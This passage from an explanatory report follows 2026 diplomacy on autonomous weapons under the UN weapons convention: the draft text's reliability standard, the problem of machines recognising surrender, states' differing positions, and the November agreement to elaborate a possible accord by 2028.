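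The July draft required target identification to be "adequately predictable and reliable", but "adequately" could mean any of Sparrow's three standards. Even the ICRC's additions would not remove the need to recognize surrender, because a weapon that attacked only tanks could still kill crew members sitting on the hull with their hands up. Sparrow thinks this case is more manageable, since a machine can fairly easily detect an open hatch and a crew outside the vehicle.

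States disagree about how much the text should achieve. Switzerland and Austria told the experts that it was less ambitious than they wanted and only a minimum basis for further work. South Korea and Canada were ready to accept it as it stood. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus but said that references to human judgment and control set no legal standard beyond existing law and that the work should not lead to a binding treaty. By August, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, 66 of them parties to the convention.

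On 21 November 2026 the convention's parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be seen as falling short. The parties decide by consensus, so any one could block a clause on surrender.
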